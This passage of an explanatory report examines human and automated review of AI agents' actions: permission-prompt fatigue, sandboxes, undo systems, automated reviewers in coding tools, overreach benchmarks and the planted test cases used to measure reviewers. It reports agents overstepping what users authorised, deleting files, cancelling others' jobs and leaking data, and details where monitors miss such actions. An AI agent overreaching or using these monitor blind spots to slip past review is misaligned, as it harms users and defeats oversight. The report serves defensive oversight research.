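In each case, escalating everything was worse. But about two-thirds of these actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, compared with 0.5% in the agent example, so the best shares to escalate don't carry over to ordinary work. The labels are also debatable, since three language-model "reviewers" with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about which actions were safe.

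Turan says the result follows from the assumed decline in reliability. It also depends on the order of the reviews, because in this model only earlier reviews make a review less reliable. If the reviewer could always take the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end would never let more danger through, since even an exhausted reviewer catches 20%. Escalating everything would then be safest, though it would take more time.

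Putting the riskiest requests first therefore seems an easy precaution when requests can wait for a batch. It would help less if people who know the list is long read faster from the start, which is the assumption behind the falling catch rates in the agent example. Neither Turan's model nor FALCON can show whether people actually do this.

### What a study of real reviewers would have to measure

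Turan proposes replacing the assumed curve with one fitted to data from real reviewers. To help set a budget, such a study would have to assign reviewers different numbers of requests at random, because if they chose their own load, careless reviewers might get through more. It would also need to measure the effect of a request's position in the sequence separately from the effect of the total number, keep harmful actions rare, and record wrong refusals as well as harmful actions caught.

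The evidence from real people is mixed so far. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but nobody assigned the number of prompts at random. The English mammogram readers, by contrast, kept finding cancers. A person reviewing an agent's actions could resemble either group, and the best budget would be very different for each.

A study would not have to be enormous to show roughly how the catch rate changes with load. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80% from one of 50% takes about 40 harmful actions at each load. Distinguishing 50% from 53%, roughly the rate at which 104 requests become as good as 20 in the example, would take thousands. A company could do without that precision, because plans this hard to tell apart stop almost the same number of harmful actions.

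### Reviewers whose accuracy drifts

A fixed fatigue curve won't fit everyone, because people improve with practice, recover after lunch and have bad days. The English mammogram readers raised fewer false alarms as they went on, but 197 radiologists in another study raised more, correctly clearing 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites that study as a reason to follow each person's record instead of assuming a particular curve.

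Their system learns how a person's accuracy tends to change over a session and takes into account whether the person's latest known decision was right. They tested it on photographs, using the accuracy curves of three annotators whose performance had drifted. With simulated people who followed these curves, it was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 points, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

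Most of the improvement came from the pattern over time. Withholding all feedback on recent answers made results at most 0.36 points worse when people behaved as they had in training. Feedback mattered more when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

Such feedback would be scarce for an agent's reviewer. Only three of the 20 daily requests in the example are harmful, and a miss may go unnoticed for weeks. The system also learns about a person only from the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it can't detect that the reviewer has recovered, so it would have to send an occasional case as a check. Mou and colleagues also warn that an employer could use these records to monitor individual workers. They have not yet tested the system with clinicians or content moderators at work.

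### How much review a reliability target takes

A company can also approach the problem from the other end, by choosing how reliable the results must be and working out how much review that takes. *READY or Not*, from the company Scale AI, does this for agents that audit patients' medical records. The agent finishes each audit and states its confidence, and audits below a threshold go to a person. The reliability of the whole system is:

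reliability = share accepted without review × accuracy on those + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The researchers tested 16 agents on 750 cases. They chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and checked it on the other half. An agent qualified for a reliability target of 76% only if its results on the second half showed, with 95% confidence, that it was at least that reliable.

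Two agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but a person needed to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Given one correct and one incorrect audit, it was more confident in the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

Results for other agents also depended heavily on their confidence figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, which left so few possible thresholds that it could qualify only by sending every audit to a person. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% with human review of just 10.9% of audits, but it did not qualify because the estimate was too close to the target to rule out a true figure below it.

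The researchers assumed, rather than measured, that reviewers get 90% of their cases right. Under this assumption, no agent could exceed 90%, and a target of 85% required people to review more than 90% of the audits from every agent. The assumption also ignores any effect of workload on reviewers' accuracy. Sonnet 5 would still meet the 76% target if its reviewers got only 68% of their cases right, but GPT-5.4's would have to get 81% right. GPT-5.4 also requires about a third more review work than Sonnet 5 and leaves less room for fatigue to lower reviewers' accuracy.

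## How to reduce the number of requests and improve the ones that remain

If reviewers get more requests than they can handle, the company can make some requests unnecessary by limiting the damage an agent can do, making mistakes reversible, or using a rule or a second model to decide instead of a person. It can also make the remaining requests easier to judge.

### Sandboxes

An agent can run commands without asking the user if it runs them in a sandbox, a restricted environment for programs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the one in Claude Code. The operating system lets the agent's commands change files only in the current working folder, and a proxy program lets them connect only to approved internet addresses. The same limits apply to any script that a command starts. The user gets a request only when a command needs access beyond these limits.

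Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The same cut in the agent example would reduce requests from 1,000 to 160 a day and review time from more than eight hours to 80 minutes. If all five harmful actions still triggered requests, one request in 32 would be harmful instead of one in 200, which should make the harmful ones harder to overlook. But the 84% figure doesn't measure the change in harm, and some harmful actions would run inside the sandbox without a request.

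A sandbox can't protect the things an agent needs for its work. Anthropic warns that an agent can still damage a project folder it can write to and, if it has network access, leak any data it can read. Sandboxes also take effort to maintain, because each new tool may need its own settings. Even so, InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours fixed limits over relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards. One advantage of fixed limits is that they don't become less effective as the number of actions grows.

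### Undo

If an agent's actions can be undone, the agent can act first and a person can decide later whether to keep the result. YoloFS, a file system for agents, puts changes in a temporary area, where a person reviews them together before they become permanent. One review can replace dozens of requests, but the person has more to judge at once.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CAPER that combines undo with automated review. CAPER takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the agent's command with network access off, and records the effects. A separate model reads a short report of those effects and decides whether they fit the user's task. If they don't, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

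This helps when a command's text doesn't show what the command will do. "Make clean" usually deletes files that a program can regenerate, but a settings file in the project determines what it deletes. In one of the paper's examples, it also deletes the source code and its history.

Of 682 tasks with a built-in hazard, 6.7% ended in harm with CAPER, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. Of 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroyed files, 7.8% ended in harm with CAPER, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. CAPER wrongly blocked 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. However, restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so actions that affect the outside world need another safeguard.

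### Narrow allow rules

An allow rule lets a particular kind of action go ahead without a request. It works best when the action can't do much harm. A rule for a code formatter, which only changes the layout of code, saves requests at little risk. A rule for every command that begins with "python" saves many more, but it allows almost any action.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had written that Python rule for Codex, the company's coding agent. In mid-2026, the share of Claude Code's command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands was rising by about one percentage point a week, according to Anthropic.

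Even a narrow rule can permit more than its author intended. An agent allowed to run a project's tests without asking, for example, can also run any code it has just added to those tests. The worst an action could do is therefore a better guide to whether to write a rule for it than how often people have approved it.

### Predicting the user's answer

In Yan's experiment, users mostly set their rules to "ask", so a system might instead learn from the answers users give to its requests. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked about 200 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with various apps. A model then predicted each person's other decisions from their earlier decisions, their background and the choices of similar people.

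The model was right 85.1% of the time, but it would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people refused. When it answered only the requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but people would still have had to answer about three-quarters of the requests. The test covered only decisions that people had marked "always" or "never", and cases they wanted to decide individually are probably harder to predict.

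With no record of a person's choices, the model was right 66.9% of the time. Granting every request would have been slightly more accurate, at 69.3%, because people granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests. A record of one to four earlier tasks raised the model's accuracy to 77.7%.

Even a perfect prediction of users' decisions would repeat their mistakes, and participants often shared data that a task didn't need. A program that answered "yes" to every Claude Code prompt would match users' answers 97% of the time without stopping any action. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that skips approval of low-risk plans for users who have approved nearly everything. It still asks about plans that touch security-sensitive files, which limits the damage if users' earlier approvals came from fatigue rather than trust.

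### Claude Code's automated reviewer

Claude Code's automated reviewer judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the design. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started with the reviewer on, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Claude Code checks each action in up to three tiers. The first allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and actions covered by the user's narrow allow rules. Broad allow rules are set aside while the reviewer model is on. The second tier allows edits to files in the project folder, because users can inspect them later with version control. The third sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the reviewer model.

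The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action goes ahead. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one is rarely needed.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removed the tool output because it might contain planted instructions. The drawback is that if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell where the ID came from.

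After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, so a false block usually delays the agent without interrupting anyone. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is available.

Anthropic reported these error rates in March 2026:

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
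| Misses among 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check reviews only the actions that the quick one has flagged, so it can remove false blocks but can't catch anything the quick one missed. At these rates, it would spare the example agent about 80 false blocks a day and let through one more harmful action every two days. If a harmful action costs $10,000 and a harmless one is worth $50, the extra harm would cost about $5,200 a day and the avoided false blocks would save at most $4,000, so the quick check alone looks better. But it would block about 85 harmless actions a day, which would repeatedly exceed the limit of 20 blocks and return the user to manual approval.

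The 17% is also uncertain. It represents about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In Anthropic's later experiment, the reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did, but the company says it can't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

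Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The reviewer's miss rate on artificial attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also added "hard denies", actions the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave the automated mode or run the command personally.

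### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex considers only actions that need to go outside a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have produced 720 requests.

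*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool. The reviewer is a small model that can open files before allowing or blocking an action, so it can check what a script does. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial overreach cases, and Anthropic's stopped 83% of its 52 real ones. These rates aren't comparable because the cases are so different. Gomes and McPeak don't give a rate for Cursor. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex reviewer, warns that the reviewer can still make mistakes and should complement a well-designed sandbox.

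### When the user hasn't said what is allowed

AmPermBench tests reviewers on 128 tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the limits are not. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to test Claude Code and found that 81% of overreach went ahead. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the second tier allows without review. Of the actions it judged, the reviewer blocked 29.7% of the overreach and 31.9% of the legitimate actions, so it was no better than chance.

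Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers missed 54% to 93% of the overreach. Yang and colleagues then had them judge the recorded actions again, with and without a sentence in the user's request that stated its limits:

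| | Misses without the sentence | Misses with it | False blocks without it | False blocks with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The high miss rates make the reviewers look worse than they are. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from certain experiments. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. Of the 143 overreach actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools. An outside human reviewer would have had to guess too, but the user could have answered a question about whose files to delete.

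Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, no agent proposed any overreach in 384 runs. A sentence at the start can therefore prevent many later requests. However, the researchers wrote these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and real users may not think of every limit that matters.

### Shared blind spots

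An agent and its reviewer often come from the same company, and in the Qwen Code test they were the same model, so they might misunderstand a request in the same way. Artificial test cases can hide this problem because the agent didn't make the mistakes in them. A reviewer's record of catching its own agent's mistakes is more informative.

Using a different model may not be enough. Yang and colleagues gave 227 of the recorded actions to nine models, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without the extra sentence, the models missed 29% to 87% of overreach, and the setup that best separated overreach from legitimate actions still missed 29% of the former and blocked 30% of the latter. All nine models lacked the same information. The test doesn't show whether a model is also more lenient towards agents from its own company.

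Users and reviewers can both miss a problem when a request leaves out the information needed to spot it. For example, a command that cancels a job by number doesn't show that the job belongs to a colleague. Even with the limits stated, the models missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations when they couldn't see the output of earlier commands, compared with 4% when they could. A person would probably benefit from seeing that output too.

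### Approving a plan

A user can approve a plan instead of each step. If software then checks every action against the plan, a job with 40 steps might need one approval for the plan and two for steps that depart from it.

Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser, lets users edit its plan before it starts and asks for approval again before irreversible actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use it for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three of those users noticed. Reviewing the plan wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because a plan to look up the prices and compare them would have been sound.

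Plan approval is therefore better for setting limits than for catching errors in the work. Plans also change when the agent meets an obstacle or the user has a new idea. Some participants wanted to see clearly how a revised plan differed from the previous one.

### Stating the consequences

A request can look harmless because the problem arose several steps earlier. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies individual invoices into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

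Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four ways to present such requests. Each of 80 volunteers used one of the four to make 12 decisions, half of which were about unsafe requests. The first, a plain prompt, gave a short description, and the second added the exact file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and linked this statement to the relevant steps.

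| | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

d′ rose from about 1.3 with the plain prompt to 1.8 with the stated consequence, so people became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones as well as more willing to refuse. Most of the gain came from giving them more information. Stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8.

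The extra reading time matters when requests are piling up. In an hour, a reviewer could answer about 220 plain prompts or 108 that state the consequences. If half the requests were unsafe, as in the experiment, the reviewer would stop about 50 unsafe requests with the plain prompts and 41 with the longer ones. The longer prompts are more useful once a company has reduced requests to a number its reviewers have time to read.

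The statements in this experiment were also accurate. In a separate test, the program that would generate them detected 107 of 120 violations, reported incomplete evidence for six and missed seven. A reviewer who trusted the program could approve those seven because its statements would not mention the violations.

### Evidence that people can check

Links to evidence let a reviewer check a statement, but people may assume the statement is true just because evidence is attached. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge an agent's answers using different summaries of its work. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions linked to screenshots, although each design was used with different tasks. People often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable.

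The researchers then tested an improved list on 12 new participants, who judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% with only the agent's standard activity record. That difference is not meaningful in such a small study. Participants recognised wrong answers faster with the list, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the standard record. Green check marks may have contributed, because they appeared even where the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

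A request should include facts that could reveal a mistake as well as those that support the agent's choice. For a folder deletion, facts that could reveal a mistake might be who owns the folder, when it was last changed and whether a backup exists. Software should look these facts up directly, since the agent's description could repeat any misunderstanding that led to the request.

### Redesigned alerts in hospitals

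Hospitals have more experience removing and redesigning alerts. The Boston cardiac unit did this with heart-rate alarms, and hospitals may also be able to remove many drug alerts. The Alabama hospital would have had about 53,000 fewer alerts in 2023 if it had hidden allergy alerts for drugs that patients had received since their allergy was recorded. But some of those patients may have reacted to the drug, so the software would first have to check for signs of a reaction.

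*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug interaction data. One graded its alerts by severity, while the other presented them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's software didn't let doctors override those. The study wasn't randomized, so other differences between the hospitals may also have affected the results.

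Making an alert hard to override can harm patients. In a randomised trial reported in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested such an alert, which warned against combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had delays in treatment they needed. Some exceptions are legitimate and urgent, so a strict block needs a quick way for a responsible person to override it.

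## How human review is tested and what the rules require

A company that has reduced the number of requests its agent makes and improved the remaining ones still needs to find out whether its reviewers catch harmful requests. It can't tell from the approval rate when harm is as rare as in the agent example, because a careful reviewer and one who refuses at random could both approve 97% of requests.

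The approval rate is more informative when many requests deserve refusal, because nobody can catch more harmful actions than they refuse:

catch rate ≤ share of requests refused ÷ share of requests that are harmful

In the example, this limit is 3% ÷ 0.5%, or 600%, so the reviewer could have caught every harmful request. If 10% of the requests were harmful, a reviewer who approved 97% could have caught at most 30% of the harmful ones. Even that wouldn't prove carelessness, since the reviewer might have carefully read requests that left out important facts.

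### Better measures of review

The most direct measure is the catch rate on planted cases, which are harmful requests that a company invents and mixes in with the real ones. The company also has to count refusals of requests it knows to be harmless, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted case. If the software plants the cases at random moments, the company can check whether the catch rate falls during a session.

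Decision times can reveal reviews that were too fast to be adequate, but they can't confirm that a slower review was careful. Nobody can judge a 40-line script in one second, but a reviewer who takes a minute may have read it closely or been doing something else. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* suggests that experts in a legal case could check the time stamps of an overseer's decisions for signs of inattention.

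A company can also give the same requests to two reviewers. Measuring how often they agree has the same weakness as the approval rate, because two people who each refuse 3% of requests at random will agree on 94% of them. A more useful measure is the percentage of one reviewer's refusals that the other shares, which would be only 3% by chance. But reviewers can agree because they make the same mistakes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence that when one person misses a target, a second person tends to miss it too.

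The predictive value of the requests measures the filter's performance rather than the reviewer's, but it helps explain the reviewer's results. If the catch rate drops just after a new rule has added many false alarms to the queue, the rule is a more likely cause than laziness. To calculate the predictive value, somebody has to thoroughly investigate a sample of requests, including approved ones, because counting refusals as the real problems would only measure the reviewer's opinion.

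### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have long used planted cases in everyday work, through a method called threat image projection. Software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray picture on the screen for 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues.

A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item is fictional. If it is, the screener checks the picture again with the item removed, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it isn't, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. Screeners also find out when they have missed a fictional item.

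The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional items they detect. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate is below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to it. The system in Buser and colleagues' study could not measure false alarms properly because it recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

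Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fictional items shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years to find out whether the hit rate reflects real ability. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners. The screeners passed 79% of these tests. A screener whose hit rate on fictional items was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

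The hit rate can therefore distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but it overstates how many real threats they would catch, partly because some of the images look artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport. In about one image in six, the weapon lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to notice. Without this effect, the overall miss rate would have risen only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

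A bigger problem was that the software often put weapons where they were easy to spot, such as in a tray holding a few loose items, whereas a real attacker would presumably choose a cluttered bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded images with little clutter, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower.

A company could test an agent's reviewers the same way by occasionally replacing the text of a permission prompt during ordinary work, as Anthropic did in its experiment. The planted requests would have to fit the user's task, because a command to wipe the whole disk during a spelling correction would be as easy to spot as a gun in an empty tray.

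### Whether planted threats improve detection

Threat image projection is also supposed to counter the low-prevalence effect by making threats less rare. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which US airport screeners worked through five sets of images. Banned objects were common only in the fourth set. Screeners detected a larger share of them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Other research suggests that such gains fade within a few dozen images, which would favour spreading planted cases through the day.

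*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this kind of spreading on students who searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding planted targets with feedback raised the share of real targets they found from 68% to 76%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the planted cases. In another experiment, students whose planted cases contained only one of the two letters got no better at finding the other. If the same is true of agents' reviewers, planting only folder deletions would not help them notice a leaked password.

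Planted cases were also far more common in these experiments than in airports. In the eye-tracking experiment, they raised the share of images with a target from 20% to 40%, whereas in airports they raise it from almost none to a few per cent. Hit rates rose over the four years of Buser and colleagues' data, but perhaps only because the screeners became familiar with the stored images, as the airport had to replace only some of them each year.

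Even adding many planted cases may mostly change how readily people report a target. When *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, volunteers seemed to find more real targets than under double reading but also to raise more false alarms. They did not become convincingly better at telling images with a target from those without one. In the first experiment, they took 23 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, up from 13.5. That extra time could cancel the benefit for an agent's reviewer with a full queue.

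Planted cases can also give false reassurance. If a screener only ever sees fictional weapons, a message that an item isn't fictional may suggest that the bag is safe, when it should make the screener more suspicious. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests, which remind screeners that a real object may be there. Covert tests also cover searches by hand, which projected images can't test.

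### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted cases. The measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could be quite different, because chance matters a great deal with so few cases. One standard way to calculate the range of plausible rates is the Wilson interval. If p is the measured rate and n is the number of cases:

95% interval = [p + 1.92 ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + 0.96 ÷ n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84 ÷ n)

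For 16 out of 20, this gives an interval of 58% to 92%. The table shows how the interval narrows if the reviewer keeps catching 80%. The last column assumes that the reviewer gets 104 alerts a day, as in the example filter, and that the company plants three cases a day, about the same rate as at the airport Buser and colleagues studied.

| Planted cases | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Working days needed |
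|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 7 |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 17 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 34 |
| 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% | 84 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% | 334 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. A month or two of planted cases would be enough to spot a reviewer who has stopped reading, but it would take far longer to notice a decline from 80% to 75%.

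Judging reviewers on a small sample is especially unfair when the result decides what happens to them. If a company retrained every reviewer who caught fewer than 14 of 20 cases, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% would have a 9% chance of failing, and one with a true rate of 60% would have a 25% chance of passing.

Airports have the same difficulty. Buser and colleagues calculated the reliability of screeners' hit rates, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.7 is acceptable for a first indication, but at least 0.8 is advisable if a low score leads to retraining. At first, a reliability of 0.7 required about 93 fictional items per screener, and 0.8 required 159. By the last half-year these numbers had doubled, probably because most screeners now scored so highly that their results hardly differed. In that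 period, 82% of screeners had seen too few items for a reliability of 0.8.

A company could replace the easiest planted cases to avoid this, as Buser and colleagues advise. It could also pool cases from all its reviewers to answer questions about the group, such as whether catch rates fall late in a session. Neither step would correct for planted cases being easier than real ones, and the interval doesn't account for this difference either.

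### What the AI Act demands

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

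The article also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but it doesn't set a catch rate or prescribe a test. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for uses such as policing and border control where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

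These duties do not apply yet. An amendment moved the deadline for systems with certain uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The deadline for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws is now 2 August 2028. An agent that only helps someone write ordinary software probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

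*Automation Bias in the AI Act* warns that providers may try to meet the duty by just adding a notice about bias. It argues that a notice wouldn't be enough, because the Act's article on human oversight requires oversight to be effective and a provider has to check whether its measures work. A violation would still be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision isn't enough to establish that automation bias caused it. Some causes of the bias also lie with the organisation that uses the system, which controls the overseers' workload. A separate article requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

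The paper suggests that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard". It predicts little support for requiring such expensive tests for every high-risk system, and proposes a checklist based on current research as an alternative. A checklist would be cheaper, but a company could complete one without learning how many errors its own overseers miss.

### Hospital alarms and cockpit alerts

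New goals from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, took effect in January 2026 and replaced its National Patient Safety Goals (Joint Commission, 2025). The *National Performance Goals* (2025) require a hospital to identify its most important alarms, considering the risk to patients if nobody responds and whether a signal adds needlessly to alarm fatigue. The hospital must also have written policies on matters such as suitable alarm settings, who may change them or turn an alarm off, and how staff monitor and respond to alarms.

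A hospital could meet both requirements without ever measuring how quickly its nurses respond to alarms. This is odd, because the same document requires hospitals to evaluate how promptly staff report critical test results, and suggests that they examine response times when they review cardiac arrests. Researchers can measure responses to ordinary alarms too, as Bonafide and colleagues did in their video study, though filming is too laborious for routine use. Process-industry standards have a similar gap. Their benchmarks cover how many alarms an operator receives, but not what the operator does about them.

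The US design rule for flight-crew alerts in large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires warnings and cautions to get the crew's attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing (quoted in FAA, 2022). Designers must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, in particular by preventing unnecessary ones. They must also let the crew suppress the attention-getting part of an alert when a fault in the alerting system causes it and it interferes with safe flying. This is the only one of the three sets of rules that directly requires designers to prevent unnecessary alerts.

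The US Department of Transportation (2013) advises that evaluations of alerting systems consider workload, confusion and the potential for crew errors. This comes closer to evidence about people than the hospital goals do, but such evaluations check whether a design suits a crew, not whether a particular pilot still responds after years of nuisance alerts. Separate rules require pilots to take regular proficiency checks.

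So none of the three explicitly requires continuing evidence that the person on duty catches problems. The EU's retraining rule for airport screeners does, at least where airports use threat image projection, because retraining there depends on each screener's measured hit rate.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are often unable to perform the oversight that such policies require. The policies can then make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to justify using a faulty algorithm.

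Green proposes institutional oversight instead, according to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*. An institution would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, and the plan would go through democratic review and approval.

One reply is that people's ability to oversee a system depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic's testers refused 14% of dangerous commands, but the airport's screeners, who had training, short shifts at the screen and regular feedback, caught 79% of covert tests. Results this far apart are a reason to test each arrangement before relying on it, rather than to give up on human review everywhere. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* provides some legal support, arguing that if awareness of bias is not enough, the requirement of effective oversight obliges companies to adopt evidence-based measures.

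The reply is weak where nobody runs the tests, and so far the AI Act doesn't clearly require them. Green's point about false assurance applies to a company that cites its approval prompts as a safeguard without knowing their catch rate. But institutional review can't replace a person who checks individual actions, because a committee that approves an agent won't be there months later when the agent is about to delete a live database.

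Testing and rules could work together if an institution made its approval of a system depend on the share of planted cases that reviewers catch, and withdrew approval when that share fell too low. Ten reviewers who each received three planted cases a day would review 250 in about nine working days, enough to estimate the group's catch rate to within roughly five percentage points.
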